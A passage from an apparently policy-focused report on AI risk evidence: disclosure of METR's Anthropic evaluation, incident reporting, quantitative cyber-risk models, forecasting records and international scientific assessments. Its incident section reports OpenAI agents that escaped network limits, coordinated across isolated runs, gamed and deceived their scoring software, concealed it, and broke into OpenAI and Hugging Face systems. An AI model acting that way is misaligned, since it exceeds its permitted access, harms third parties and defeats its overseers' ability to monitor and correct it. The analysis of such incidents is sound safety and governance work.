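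A British House of Commons committee raised that distinction with Anthropic in December 2026, after asking for the full METR report. Anthropic refused in a letter of 4 December, but conceded that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work" (White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). The committee's chair replied the same day that commercial sensitivity did not rule out confidential disclosure to a parliamentary committee, and he asked for a copy on those terms by 11 December (Byrne (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*).

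Sharing evidence confidentially creates a security risk, because every extra copy could be stolen. METR's *Updates* describe two security incidents at the organisation in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models in one, and probed its public-facing systems in the other. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive, but a parliamentary committee may be an easier target than a specialist evaluator. A secure reading room, where officials can inspect the evidence without taking it away, would lower the risk.

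Anthropic's remedy is to embed evaluators with access like an employee's. It says they need expertise and independence, which includes holding no equity in the company. This solves the access problem, but the company still selects the evaluators and controls what they can publish. A regulator could fix much of that by choosing the evaluators and receiving an unredacted copy of their work.

Researchers without an agreement also risk a closed account or a lawsuit, because testing whether a public model will help with a crime may break the developer's terms of use. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and colleagues asked developers to promise not to punish people who do such research in good faith and disclose their findings responsibly. A law could make that promise binding. This would help researchers study released models, but it would not give them access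 to unreleased models or to logs of what ordinary users do.

The main problem with incident reports is getting companies to be candid without giving them immunity for the harm they cause. American aviation partly solves this by letting pilots report close calls to NASA, which removes their names and cannot punish them. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days, but the waiver doesn't cover crimes or accidents. A similar system for AI could protect reports of near-misses while leaving companies liable for actual damage.

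Courts and prosecutors can also force disclosure. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that California's attorney general served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena over its model security. Mowshowitz backs a proposal for Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the full METR report. Subpoenas are slow and adversarial, and they work only for someone who already suspects there is something to find.

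### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

The incident behind California's subpoena is the best-documented case so far of AI agents causing trouble outside their developer's control. Between May and July 2026, OpenAI was training and testing agents on cybersecurity tasks. The agents got past network restrictions, communicated across runs meant to stay separate, cheated the software that scored them and tried to hide it. They also broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No human directed the individual steps, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*.

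| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| **May** | The activity that led to the break-in begins |
| **8–13 July** | The main attack takes place |
| **16 July** | Hugging Face discloses an attack by an AI agent, without knowing whose it is |
| **17 July** | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
| **20 July** | OpenAI finds evidence that its agents were responsible |
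| **21 July** | OpenAI says so publicly |
| **29 July** | Hugging Face publishes a technical account |
| **26 August** | OpenAI publishes a 37-page report, and METR and Redwood Research publish a 91-page analysis |
| **21 September** | The UN panel publishes its brief |

Most of these dates come from Forlini (2026), *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. OpenAI went public a day after it found the evidence, faster than either American state law would have required had it applied. The delay came earlier, because OpenAI did not know for a week what its agents had done. It later admitted that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

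The victim's disclosure mattered a great deal because Hugging Face told the public about the attack before anyone knew who was behind it. The first accounts were otherwise hard to learn from. OpenAI and Hugging Face gave materially different descriptions of how the agents got in, and OpenAI did not say which data they had reached or for how long (The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). Hugging Face's chief executive called for "radical transparency" (ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack*).

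Hugging Face's security team tried to use leading AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but the models' safety filters blocked the work, so the team used an open-weight model instead. OpenAI then gave Hugging Face access to its models without the restrictive filters. Other companies could arrange such access before they are attacked, but only because Hugging Face wrote about the problem.

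The outside analysis produced findings that neither company had supplied. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, about 1,300 agent transcripts, including the models' written reasoning. The investigators identified 1,200 agents that had exchanged messages and found that 700 of them took part in the attack. They concluded that the agents could already produce the answers to the test and were mainly trying to learn how the scoring software worked, so that it would accept them. Many news reports had described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers.

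OpenAI had asked for this analysis and limited it to 7–13 July. The analysis shows what the agents did that week, but it doesn't cover the two months before, when staff might have noticed that something was wrong. For that period, the public depends largely on OpenAI's own account.

### A failure of the model or of the company

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts appointed by the General Assembly, made the incident the subject of its first thematic brief. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026) presents the main findings. According to the panel's co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, researchers had long warned of three conditions for losing control of AI: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. In this incident, all three occurred together in a real system.

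The panel's "immediate lesson" was that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked and that safeguards were falling behind capabilities. Its graver concern was that current training methods can give agents goals that nobody intended, and that such agents may deliberately break safety rules and hide their actions. It did not estimate the probability of a severe loss of control, but warned that stopping these agents did not guarantee that people could control more capable ones. It also found that no company or country sees enough incidents to spot every emerging pattern, which is the best argument for sharing reports across borders. The brief reviews methods from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity but does not recommend any.

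In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue that the panel presented a corporate failure as a technical one, because the system did what OpenAI had built it to do. In their view, harmful shortcuts are the logical result when a company gives agents a fixed goal, removes the legitimate ways to reach it and enforces few limits. They think that saying agents "cheat" or have motives shifts blame from the company to the software, and that a model's written reasoning is plausible text that doesn't prove intent. They would rely more on corporate liability, which gives governments grounds to act without settling the debate about catastrophe.

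They are right that the framing affects who pays and what gets fixed. But the panel did name poor security as the immediate lesson, and explained that it used words such as "cheat" as shorthand for observable behaviour. Although one side calls what happened misalignment and the other calls it bad engineering, both agree that OpenAI rewarded agents for passing a test and that the agents found a way to pass that OpenAI didn't want.

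The two explanations differ on what would happen at a more careful company. If the cause was poor security and supervision, ordinary standards and the threat of lawsuits should prevent most repeats. If the cause was the way developers train agents, a careful company would contain the damage better but still end up with agents that look for a way out. More facts could help distinguish between them.

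| Missing fact | Evidence for a company failure | Evidence for a training problem |
|---|---|---|
| **The exact instructions** | They set no clear limits | They ruled out such actions, and the agents took them anyway |
| **A rerun in a sealed environment, with solvable tasks and clear rules** | The behaviour mostly disappears | The behaviour continues |
| **The same setup with other developers' models** | Few of them behave this way | Most of them do |
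| **What OpenAI's staff saw from May to early July** | Clear warnings that they ignored | Little that competent monitoring would have caught |
| **How earlier versions of the model behaved** | The same from the start | Worse as training went on |

Some of the evidence is already available. OpenAI reported that unintended communication between agents "rose sharply over the course of training", which supports the panel. It also found that agents behaved worst when they had a large budget and a task that might be impossible, which fits Tucker and colleagues' account. Forlini notes that OpenAI left out the prompt its researchers used, so nobody outside the company can judge the first row. The figures of 1,200 and 700 also can't be used to calculate a rate without a total that includes agents that never joined the exchange of messages.

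OpenAI could publish the instructions now. An AI safety institute could do the reruns under a confidentiality agreement, but it would need access to the models, including a research prototype that OpenAI has not released. Evidence of what the staff saw is more likely to come out in court. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, blaming its lack of safeguards for the break-in, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (2026). A settlement could keep this evidence sealed, leaving it available to California's lawyers but not to regulators in other countries.

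## Estimating harms that have not yet happened

A government may have to decide whether to require developers to guard against an AI-assisted attack on a power grid before one has ever happened. Incident reports don't help much with that decision. Nuclear engineers had the same problem with reactor disasters and found a way to estimate their probability without waiting for one to happen.

In 1981 the nuclear risk analysts Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick defined risk as the answers to three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and how bad it would be. Analysts can answer them for a disaster that has never happened by splitting it into smaller events. A type of reactor may never have melted down, but its pumps and valves fail often enough for analysts to estimate a failure rate. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) describes the American *Reactor Safety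 Study* of 1975 as the first large-scale attempt to combine such rates into the probability of a catastrophe.

One way to estimate a technology's risk is to list the scenarios in which it could cause harm and add up the risk from each. This method doesn't transfer easily to AI. A nuclear reactor's designers can list most of the ways its parts may fail, but people can use general-purpose AI for almost anything, so any list of scenarios will be incomplete and the total will probably be too low.

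### Multiplying the steps

A simple risk model for cyberattacks estimates the expected loss per year by multiplying the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a successful attempt.

Modest help from AI at every step of an attack can have a large effect, because the attack's chance of success is the product of the chances of completing each step. Suppose an attack has five steps, and a criminal has a 50% chance of completing each one once the earlier ones are done. The whole attack succeeds about 3% of the time. If AI raises each chance to 60%, the attack succeeds nearly 8% of the time, about 2.5 times as often.

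Estimating a harm from the steps that lead to it works only if analysts know how the steps are related. Jackson and colleagues report that most current risk models assume the inputs are independent. But an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. Ten inputs form 45 pairs that might be related, and estimating all 45 relationships could add more uncertainty than it removes.

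The most detailed public example is *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), from the non-profit SaferAI. It models nine kinds of attack, from invoice fraud by amateurs to espionage by states. One is a ransomware attack on firms with 75 to 250 employees, in which criminals lock a firm's files and demand payment. The researchers first estimated how common this attack would be without AI.

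| Input without AI | Low estimate | Most likely | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Criminal groups** | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| **Attempts per group per year** | 75 | 200 | 500 |
| **Attempts per year** (the two multiplied) | 75 | 2,000 | 20,000 |

To get ten groups, they started from about 700 criminal affiliates that rent ransomware from its makers. They assumed that about 200 were groups of the right size and skill, and that 40% of those targeted firms of this size. Industry reports suggested that 40% of the groups left both steal and lock data, and that 29% of those get in through a software flaw. This leaves about nine groups, which they rounded to ten. Although ransomware is a common crime with years of records, the high estimate for attempts is more than 250 times the low one.

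### Asking the experts

No records show how AI will change these inputs, so Murray and colleagues asked cybersecurity experts. They approached 43, and nine agreed to take part. The researchers asked what an input would become if criminals had an AI that could solve a particular hacking problem and every easier one. The problems came from two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench.

They followed a procedure known as IDEA, for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate":

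1. Each expert works alone and gives four numbers for every question: the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the first two.
2. The experts meet to compare their reasons. The facilitators here were superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting competitions.
3. Each expert then gives a second set of numbers, again alone.
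4. Analysts combine the answers without forcing agreement.

The discussion lets people correct misunderstandings, and the private second round reduces the pressure to follow the most confident speaker. To combine the answers, a computer picks an expert at random, draws a value for each input from that expert's ranges, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion paper, explains that this technique, Monte Carlo simulation, gives a spread of possible losses instead of a single figure.

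The procedure didn't remove every mistake. One expert, who had apparently overlooked the baseline, gave a value with AI that was a third of the value without it. Another gave the same answer for the easiest and hardest hacking problems. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about the chance of completing a step.

Each expert made fifty estimates for one scenario, which took too much time to repeat for the other eight. For those, Murray and colleagues had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five different cybersecurity experts. On the ransomware scenario, which both groups assessed, the AI's probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but its quantities were up to 70% lower. These gaps compound when the quantities are multiplied together. If the AI's figures for attackers, attempts and damage are each 55% lower than the humans',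 its total is about 11 times lower. In the actual results, the humans' estimate of how much AI increased the risk was sometimes more than ten times the AI's.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the expected loss was higher with the AI of autumn 2025 than without it, and the largest increase was in amateur phishing. The expected loss fell in the other two, state espionage and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts predicted that AI tools might hinder skilled attackers, but part of the fall occurred because they often gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which cut off the very high values that had been pulling up the average.

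Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They assumed that criminals have unrestricted access to the AI and that defenders don't respond, two assumptions that raise the estimates. They also left out entirely new kinds of attack, which lowers the total. Their results are more useful for seeing where experts disagree and which steps of an attack AI might make easier.

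Jackson and colleagues also describe an approach that includes the defenders. It uses a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each event depends on the events leading into it, to estimate the chance that a cyber threat crosses a preset limit. Analysts can update the network when new test results arrive, but it quickly becomes hard to fill in as factors are added. An event that depends on five yes-or-no factors needs 32 probabilities, and one that depends on ten needs 1,024.

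Analysts can't check either kind of risk model against catastrophes that haven't happened, but they can check individual steps against real data, change one input at a time to see which inputs matter most, and compare several models. Even if two models give different estimates of the yearly damage, the same safeguard may be the most effective in both.

### The level of loss and the change in it

An invented example shows why a ranking can be more reliable than an estimate of the loss. Suppose criminals attempt an attack 10 to 100 times a year, each attempt has a 1% to 10% chance of success, and each success causes $1 million to $10 million in damage. AI then multiplies the chance of success by 1.5.

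| | Every input at its lowest | Every input at its highest |
|---|---|---|
| **Attempts per year** | 10 | 100 |
| **Chance of success** | 1% | 10% |
| **Damage per success** | $1 million | $10 million |
| **Yearly loss without AI** | $0.1 million | $100 million |
| **Yearly loss with AI** | $0.15 million | $150 million |
| **Loss that AI adds** | $0.05 million | $50 million |
| **Ratio of loss with AI to loss without it** | 1.5 | 1.5 |

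The level of loss is uncertain by a factor of a thousand, but the ratio is the same in both columns because the unknown inputs cancel. Researchers can also measure the ratio directly with an uplift study. Even in the small laboratory biology trial described earlier, the upper end of the 95% interval for the ratio was less than four times the lower end.

The thousandfold range also overstates the uncertainty about the level, because the three inputs are unlikely to all be at the same extreme. If each input is equally likely to fall anywhere in its range on a logarithmic scale, the yearly loss without AI has a 90% chance of being between about $0.5 million and $21 million. On this scale, damage of $1–2 million is as likely as damage of $5–10 million. The median yearly loss is about $3 million, but a few combinations with very large losses raise the average to about $6 million.

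Whether a regulator needs the ratio or the level depends on the decision:

| Decision | What it needs | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two safeguards to require first | Ratio | Both reduce the same unknown loss |
| Whether a new AI model adds more than, say, 20% to an existing risk | Ratio | The limit is relative |
| Whether a safeguard is worth its cost | Level | The cost is in dollars, so the benefit must be too |
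| Whether expected damage exceeds a fixed sum | Level | The limit is absolute |
| How much insurance developers must carry | Level, especially the worst plausible losses | The insurer has to pay the actual claims |

Suppose a safeguard costs $1 million a year and would remove all the loss that AI adds. It pays for itself only if the loss without AI is above $2 million, which has about a two in three chance under the assumptions above. A government might reasonably go ahead, but it could not determine from the ratio alone, even if it knew the ratio exactly, whether the safeguard would pay for itself.

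The ratio of risk with AI to today's risk is easier to estimate than the level of risk only when AI changes little besides the chance of success. If AI multiplies the chance of success by 1.5 and the number of attempts by anything from 1 to 10, the total ratio could be anywhere from 1.5 to 15. This is a realistic worry because the experts in Murray and colleagues' study disagreed most about quantities. The ratio also has no meaning when today's risk is zero. If amateurs never attack uranium plants today and AI makes such an attack possible, analysts have to estimate the new level of risk directly.

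*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a range of analyses, from naming the worst case to drawing a family of curves that show how likely each amount of harm is and how confident the analysts are. A regulator worried about rare disasters needs something close to the curves, because rare disasters and frequent small losses can have the same average harm.

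### How good the forecasts have been

Risk models depend on forecasts of what AI will be able to do, which can be checked within months or years. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, began regularly surveying a panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public about AI. One panellist, Todd, scored his own forecasts and other people's in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

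| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **Top score on FrontierMath**, a hard maths benchmark, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, more bullish than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| **Top score on LiveCodeBench Pro**, a coding benchmark, by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| **Length of task AI completes 80% of the time**, by the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
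| **Share of work tasks done with AI help**, at the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| **Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic**, by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| **AI solves a famous open maths problem** | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | Apparently September 2026, though the solution had not been formally validated when Todd wrote |

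Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have a large effect on GDP or employment.

These errors are correlated. Todd explains that progress had sped up in 2024 and that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last. The faster trend did last, so people who had expected a slowdown were wrong on many questions. Averaging many forecasts doesn't correct an error that most of the forecasters share.

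Other evaluations have found forecasts to be more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares a survey's median forecasts for 2025 with the results. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The largest error was on Cybench, where the forecast was 20 percentage points too low. Cybench is one of the two hacking benchmarks in Murray and colleagues' risk model, so a regulator who combined the survey forecasts with that model would have predicted too late a date for the extra risk.

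Some forecasts have also overestimated the pace of AI progress. The scenario *AI 2027*, published in 2025, described extremely fast progress. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), by two of the scenario's writers, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later revised to about 75%. A regulator drafting a rule that takes two years to come into force should therefore plan for a range of dates, including some well before the median forecast.

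Governments can use scenarios to estimate future harms without choosing one forecast. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which draws on scenarios from the OECD and forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute, describes three plausible paths to 2030: progress slows or stops, perhaps for lack of data or energy; it continues at the current rate; or it accelerates dramatically, for example because AI speeds up AI research. METR's later findings at Anthropic are evidence for acceleration. A government can check whether a proposed rule would make sense on all three paths, and add a review date if it wouldn't.

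AI systems have become good forecasters, which could make large risk models much cheaper. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a team of the ten best bots trailed a team of ten professional forecasters by about 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the gap had fallen to 0.26 points by summer 2026, far too small to distinguish from chance. The choice of bots still matters, since a team of all 274 did much worse. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute concluded in July that AI had probably caught up with skilled people on a separate benchmark.

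Those results mostly concern ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. A risk model needs answers to conditional questions, such as how many more attacks there would be if criminals had a better AI. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional forecasting among the tasks where researchers still have to find out how well AI performs.

### Probabilities of catastrophe

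Unlike forecasts of benchmark scores, forecasts of human extinction by 2100 cannot be checked against results within a year, and the available estimates differ widely. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a months-long tournament in which participants tried to persuade each other, but few changed their minds. At the end, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

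Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, use these figures to argue that governments should ignore such probabilities. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they say a forecaster can justify a probability in three ways, none of which works here:

- **Past cases.** Car insurers have records of similar drivers, but there is no comparable record for extinction by AI.
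- **Theory.** Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have counted thousands of small ones and understand the physics. Nobody has such a theory of AI development and how societies respond to it.
- **Personal judgement.** A good record might justify trusting someone's hunch, but a record on elections is little evidence of skill at predicting extinction.

The blogger titotal argues in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that a trend line through deaths caused by AI so far would probably give a very low risk of extinction, but it would describe current technology and not the future systems that people are worried about.

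Narayanan and Kapoor add that a forecaster who exaggerates rare risks would be almost impossible to catch. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same, except for giving 1% whenever the true probability is lower. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the two forecasters differ on only one question in a hundred. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take around 100 million forecasts to tell them apart with one standard scoring rule, and around a trillion with another.

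So many questions are needed because nearly all of them concern ordinary events. A test made up of rare events would need far fewer. If someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events and none of them happens, they have probably been overestimating the risk, because if 1% were correct, that would happen only about 5% of the time. Such a test can detect exaggeration about rare events, but someone who is well calibrated on floods and bank failures may still be wrong about AI, which is a harder problem.

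Narayanan and Kapoor also make the political argument that a government that restricts what people may do should be able to explain why, and that it can't explain a number that rests on a hunch. They do not object to forecasts of AI milestones or economic effects, and they favour policies that would help even if the risk of extinction is negligible. A reader of their essay replied that uncertainty means the risk could be high as well as low. That reasoning suggests choosing policies that would help if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor also make a forecast of their own when they say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk.

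Another reply is that governments can't avoid probabilities by declining to state them. Suppose a rule costs $1 billion a year and would halve the chance of a disaster that would cost $10 trillion. The rule is worth having if the yearly chance of the disaster is above 0.02%, and a government that rejects it on cost grounds is acting as if the chance is lower. Estimates only need to be precise enough to show whether the chance is above 0.02%. If all the serious estimates are above that figure, their disagreement doesn't affect the decision, but often some will be below it. One study that Lohn cites found a 250-fold gap between a group of sceptics, at 0.1%, and a group of concerned experts, at 25%.

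Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, suggests that part of the gap comes from asking for a single number. He gives the example of a six-sided die of which you have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. You know that at least one side in six has a star, and up to four could. Someone asked for a probability might say one in three, based on the sides they have seen. One in six, four in six and one in three are all reasonable answers, but to different questions.

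Lohn proposes that experts divide 100% among certainty that a catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. A forecast of 25% could come from someone who is 25% certain of catastrophe and 75% certain of safety, or from someone who puts 0.1% on catastrophe, 0.3% on safety and 99.6% on ignorance. The first person has a good deal of evidence against a catastrophe, while the second has almost no evidence either way and might change their estimate completely after one good study. A minister would want to know which kind of forecast they had been given, although the numbers behind both are still subjective.

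A government might not be able to decide what to do from even an accurate probability of harm, because that probability depends on what the government does. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay illustrated this with an asteroid. If astronomers were sure that engineers would deflect it, they would put the chance of a collision near zero, but that would be no reason to cancel the deflection. Forecasters may likewise give a low probability of harm from AI because they assume that governments will regulate it well. They could avoid the confusion by giving one probability with a proposed rule and another without it.

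## Combining the evidence into an assessment governments accept

A minister who asks how dangerous AI-assisted cyberattacks are will get conflicting test scores, incident reports, risk models and forecasts. Few ministries have the staff to weigh them all. Governments that faced this problem with climate change and radiation turned to scientific assessments. In these, appointed experts review existing research on questions that matter to governments and judge which findings are credible and where evidence is lacking.

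Governments will use that judgement only if they trust who made it and how. Even an excellent assessment may have little influence if ministers regard it as another country's project, but getting every government to approve it may mean losing its most important findings.

### Three ways to organise the work

The usual model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the United Nations established in 1988. AI has two assessments, the International AI Safety Report and the reports of the UN's scientific panel on AI. Yoshua Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel with the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa.

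*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) and *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) describe the IPCC's procedures, which give governments much more control than either AI assessment does.

| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Origin** | The United Nations, 1988 | The Bletchley summit, 2023 | General Assembly resolution A/RES/79/325, August 2025 |
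| **Who sets the questions** | Governments help to define them | The chair and writers, within the summit's mandate | The panel, within a mandate that excludes military AI |
| **Who writes it** | Experts whom a bureau picks from nominations, with a balance of regions, disciplines and sexes | A team of more than 30, led by the chair | 40 experts whom the Secretary-General proposed and the General Assembly appointed for three years |
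| **What governments do with the text** | Approve the summaries for policymakers line by line | Nominate experts who give technical feedback | Nothing before publication |
| **How it expresses confidence** | Defined terms, some tied to probabilities | A judgement in words for each risk, with the gaps in the evidence | "Broad consensus", ordinary hedges and a list of open questions |
| **Conflicts of interest** | A detailed published policy | Contributors' affiliations listed, with companies among the reviewers | UN conduct rules and a promise to take no outside instructions |
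| **Policy recommendations** | None, though one group assesses ways to cut emissions | None | None, under its mandate |
| **How often** | Every six to seven years | Yearly, with interim updates | Yearly, with thematic briefs |

IPCC authors meet repeatedly and settle disputes by argument instead of voting. If they can't agree, they can describe the competing interpretations. They control the long scientific reports, while governments approve the short summaries that most officials read.

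### Credibility, legitimacy and speed

Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, describes the central tension between scientific credibility and political legitimacy in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Credibility depends on sound methods and the freedom to publish findings that governments dislike, while legitimacy depends on governments feeling that the experts answered their questions and understood their circumstances. Too much government involvement damages credibility, but experts who ignore governments may produce an assessment nobody uses.

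Line-by-line approval gives a report considerable legitimacy. A government that has approved a sentence can't easily dispute it in later negotiations, and Bommasani notes that the IPCC's reports have been closely tied to the Kyoto and Paris climate agreements. But the process also lets governments press for milder wording. Participants at the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe said the IPCC had historically understated the pace of climate change relative to the upper range of its models. They expected similar pressure on an AI assessment, because frontier developers have strong commercial and geopolitical reasons to play down their systems' risks.

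Approval and outside review also take time, and delay matters more for AI than for the climate. In its first report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that AI can complete doubled every four to seven months. At one doubling every six months, that length would grow fourfold in a year and about 4,000-fold in six years. If AI assessments followed the IPCC's timetable, one published just before ChatGPT's release could still be the current edition today.

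Some UN bodies give governments a smaller role. Governments commission reports from the UN's committee on atomic radiation, supply it with data and review its drafts, but they don't approve the text. Pouget and colleagues thought this arrangement would suit AI less well. Radiation science is fairly stable, and the committee avoids both the economic benefits of nuclear technology and safety standards. An AI panel can't avoid the economics, since many governments care about the benefits at least as much as the risks.

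The countries that negotiated the UN's AI panel disagreed about this choice. Oweke, who negotiated for one side, reports that developing countries wanted a limited channel through which governments could guide the panel's administration, and more say in nominating experts, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. The panel ended up with full discretion over its reports. This lets it work faster and protects its reports from political editing, but governments don't commit to the reports as they would if they approved the text themselves.

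### Saying how sure the experts are

The IPCC gives its authors two scales. The likelihood scale assigns probabilities to ordinary words, so "likely" means at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90%, and "virtually certain" at least 99%. The confidence scale runs from "very low" to "very high" and depends on how good the evidence is and how well it agrees.

The scales are separate because two experts can give the same probability based on very different amounts of evidence, as Lohn also recognises.

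Defining each likelihood term as a probability range keeps officials in different countries from interpreting the same word differently. It also makes political bargaining easier to detect. If a government gets "very likely" softened to "likely", the minimum probability falls from 90% to 66%, and scientists can ask what evidence justified the change. They can't ask this about a change from "could" to "may" when neither word has a defined probability.

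For some AI risks, experts can't defend any probability, but they can still use the confidence scale. A finding of "low confidence" is useful if they explain whether the studies are few, poor or contradictory. An assessment can also include disagreements. Pouget and colleagues write that the Irish representative on the Safety Report's advisory panel objected that the tone of the 2024 interim edition was "excessively negative". The writers printed the objection and kept their text. In an IPCC plenary, Ireland could have withheld its approval until the wording changed.

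### What the UN panel found

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026, less than four months after its first meeting. The report's central warning is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities. It covers seven areas, including health, the economy, human rights and child safety, and gives considerable space to AI's benefits.

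| Subject | What the panel reported | How it expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| **Cybersecurity** | Attackers tricked widely used coding agents in up to 84% of attempts. Monthly security fixes in the Firefox browser rose from 20–30 in 2025 to 423 in April 2026 | It gave the highest success rate for attacks, but not a typical one |
| **Jobs** | Employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations fell by about 15% relative to others, while Danish data show almost no effect | It could not draw a clear conclusion about the overall effect |
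| **Economic growth** | Estimates range from under 1% extra productivity over ten years to a tenfold rise in output under full automation | It gave the range and the main reason for the disagreement |
| **Education** | In a Turkish trial, students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice but worse once it was gone. A tutor that gave hints raised practice scores by 127% and reduced the later harm | It drew a general lesson about design from one main experiment |
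| **Biological weapons** | AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop and use them | It called the actual extent of the risk "poorly understood" |
| **Children** | An estimated 1.2 million children in 11 countries have had their images turned into sexual deepfakes | It marked the figure as an estimate |
| **Governance** | More than 40 types of instrument exist, and they rarely measure real-world effects | It called the evidence on whether they work "thin" |

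The panel's broad membership brought in evidence that a narrower group might have missed. For example, translation software has rendered "intravenous antibiotics" as "intravenous insecticides" in Tigrinya, a language that 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. The panel also warned that most research on AI's effects comes from rich, English-speaking countries and may not apply where most of the world's workers live.

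The members describe the text as a "broad consensus" that no member has to endorse in full, and they use no graded scale to show how sure they were. A reader can't tell whether all 40 accepted a particular sentence or a dozen had doubts.

The passage on biological weapons shows what a confidence scale would add. The panel writes that studies show AI progressively lowering the expertise threshold. But the largest laboratory trial of novices, described earlier, found no significant gain from mid-2025 models. IPCC authors would probably have separated the two claims, assigning high confidence to the claim that models can answer difficult laboratory questions and low confidence to the claim that they enable a beginner to make a weapon. A regulator deciding whether to restrict a model needs to know which claim the evidence supports.

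The panel handled economic growth better. It cited a large survey whose median forecast was that AI would contribute about 1.2% a year to American productivity growth by 2030, or up to 2% if AI advances rapidly. Most of the experts' disagreement remained even when they assumed the same pace of AI progress, so it was mainly about how the labour market would absorb the technology. A finance ministry can use that finding to decide what to research next, which it could not do with an average or a word like "uncertain".

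The preliminary report shows signs of haste. In the summary, the panel writes that more than 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945. In the chapter on the economy, the figure is about 60%, covers only the United States, and starts from 1940. The discrepancy is minor, but outside reviewers often catch such errors, and the panel planned to hold its wider consultation with external experts after the preliminary report.

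Parts of the text also strain the panel's mandate to avoid prescribing policy. Its members write that companies need legal incentives to develop safer systems, and call a UN-based platform a "promising option" for talks between governments, scientists and developers. At the launch, Ressa said the risks "are too high", according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). But each country sets its own level of protection, and so decides for itself how much risk is too much. A government that rejects the policy advice now has an excuse to dismiss the science as well.

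In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) raises a more basic objection by comparing the panel's definition of AI with earlier official ones. The OECD's 2019 definition referred to "human-defined objectives" and to systems "designed to operate" with some autonomy. The OECD dropped both phrases in 2023, and the EU's AI Act restored the reference to design. The UN panel describes AI as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act", and mentions neither objectives nor designers. Salvaggio thinks this wording makes AI seem to come from nowhere and will lead policymakers to overlook the people responsible for it.

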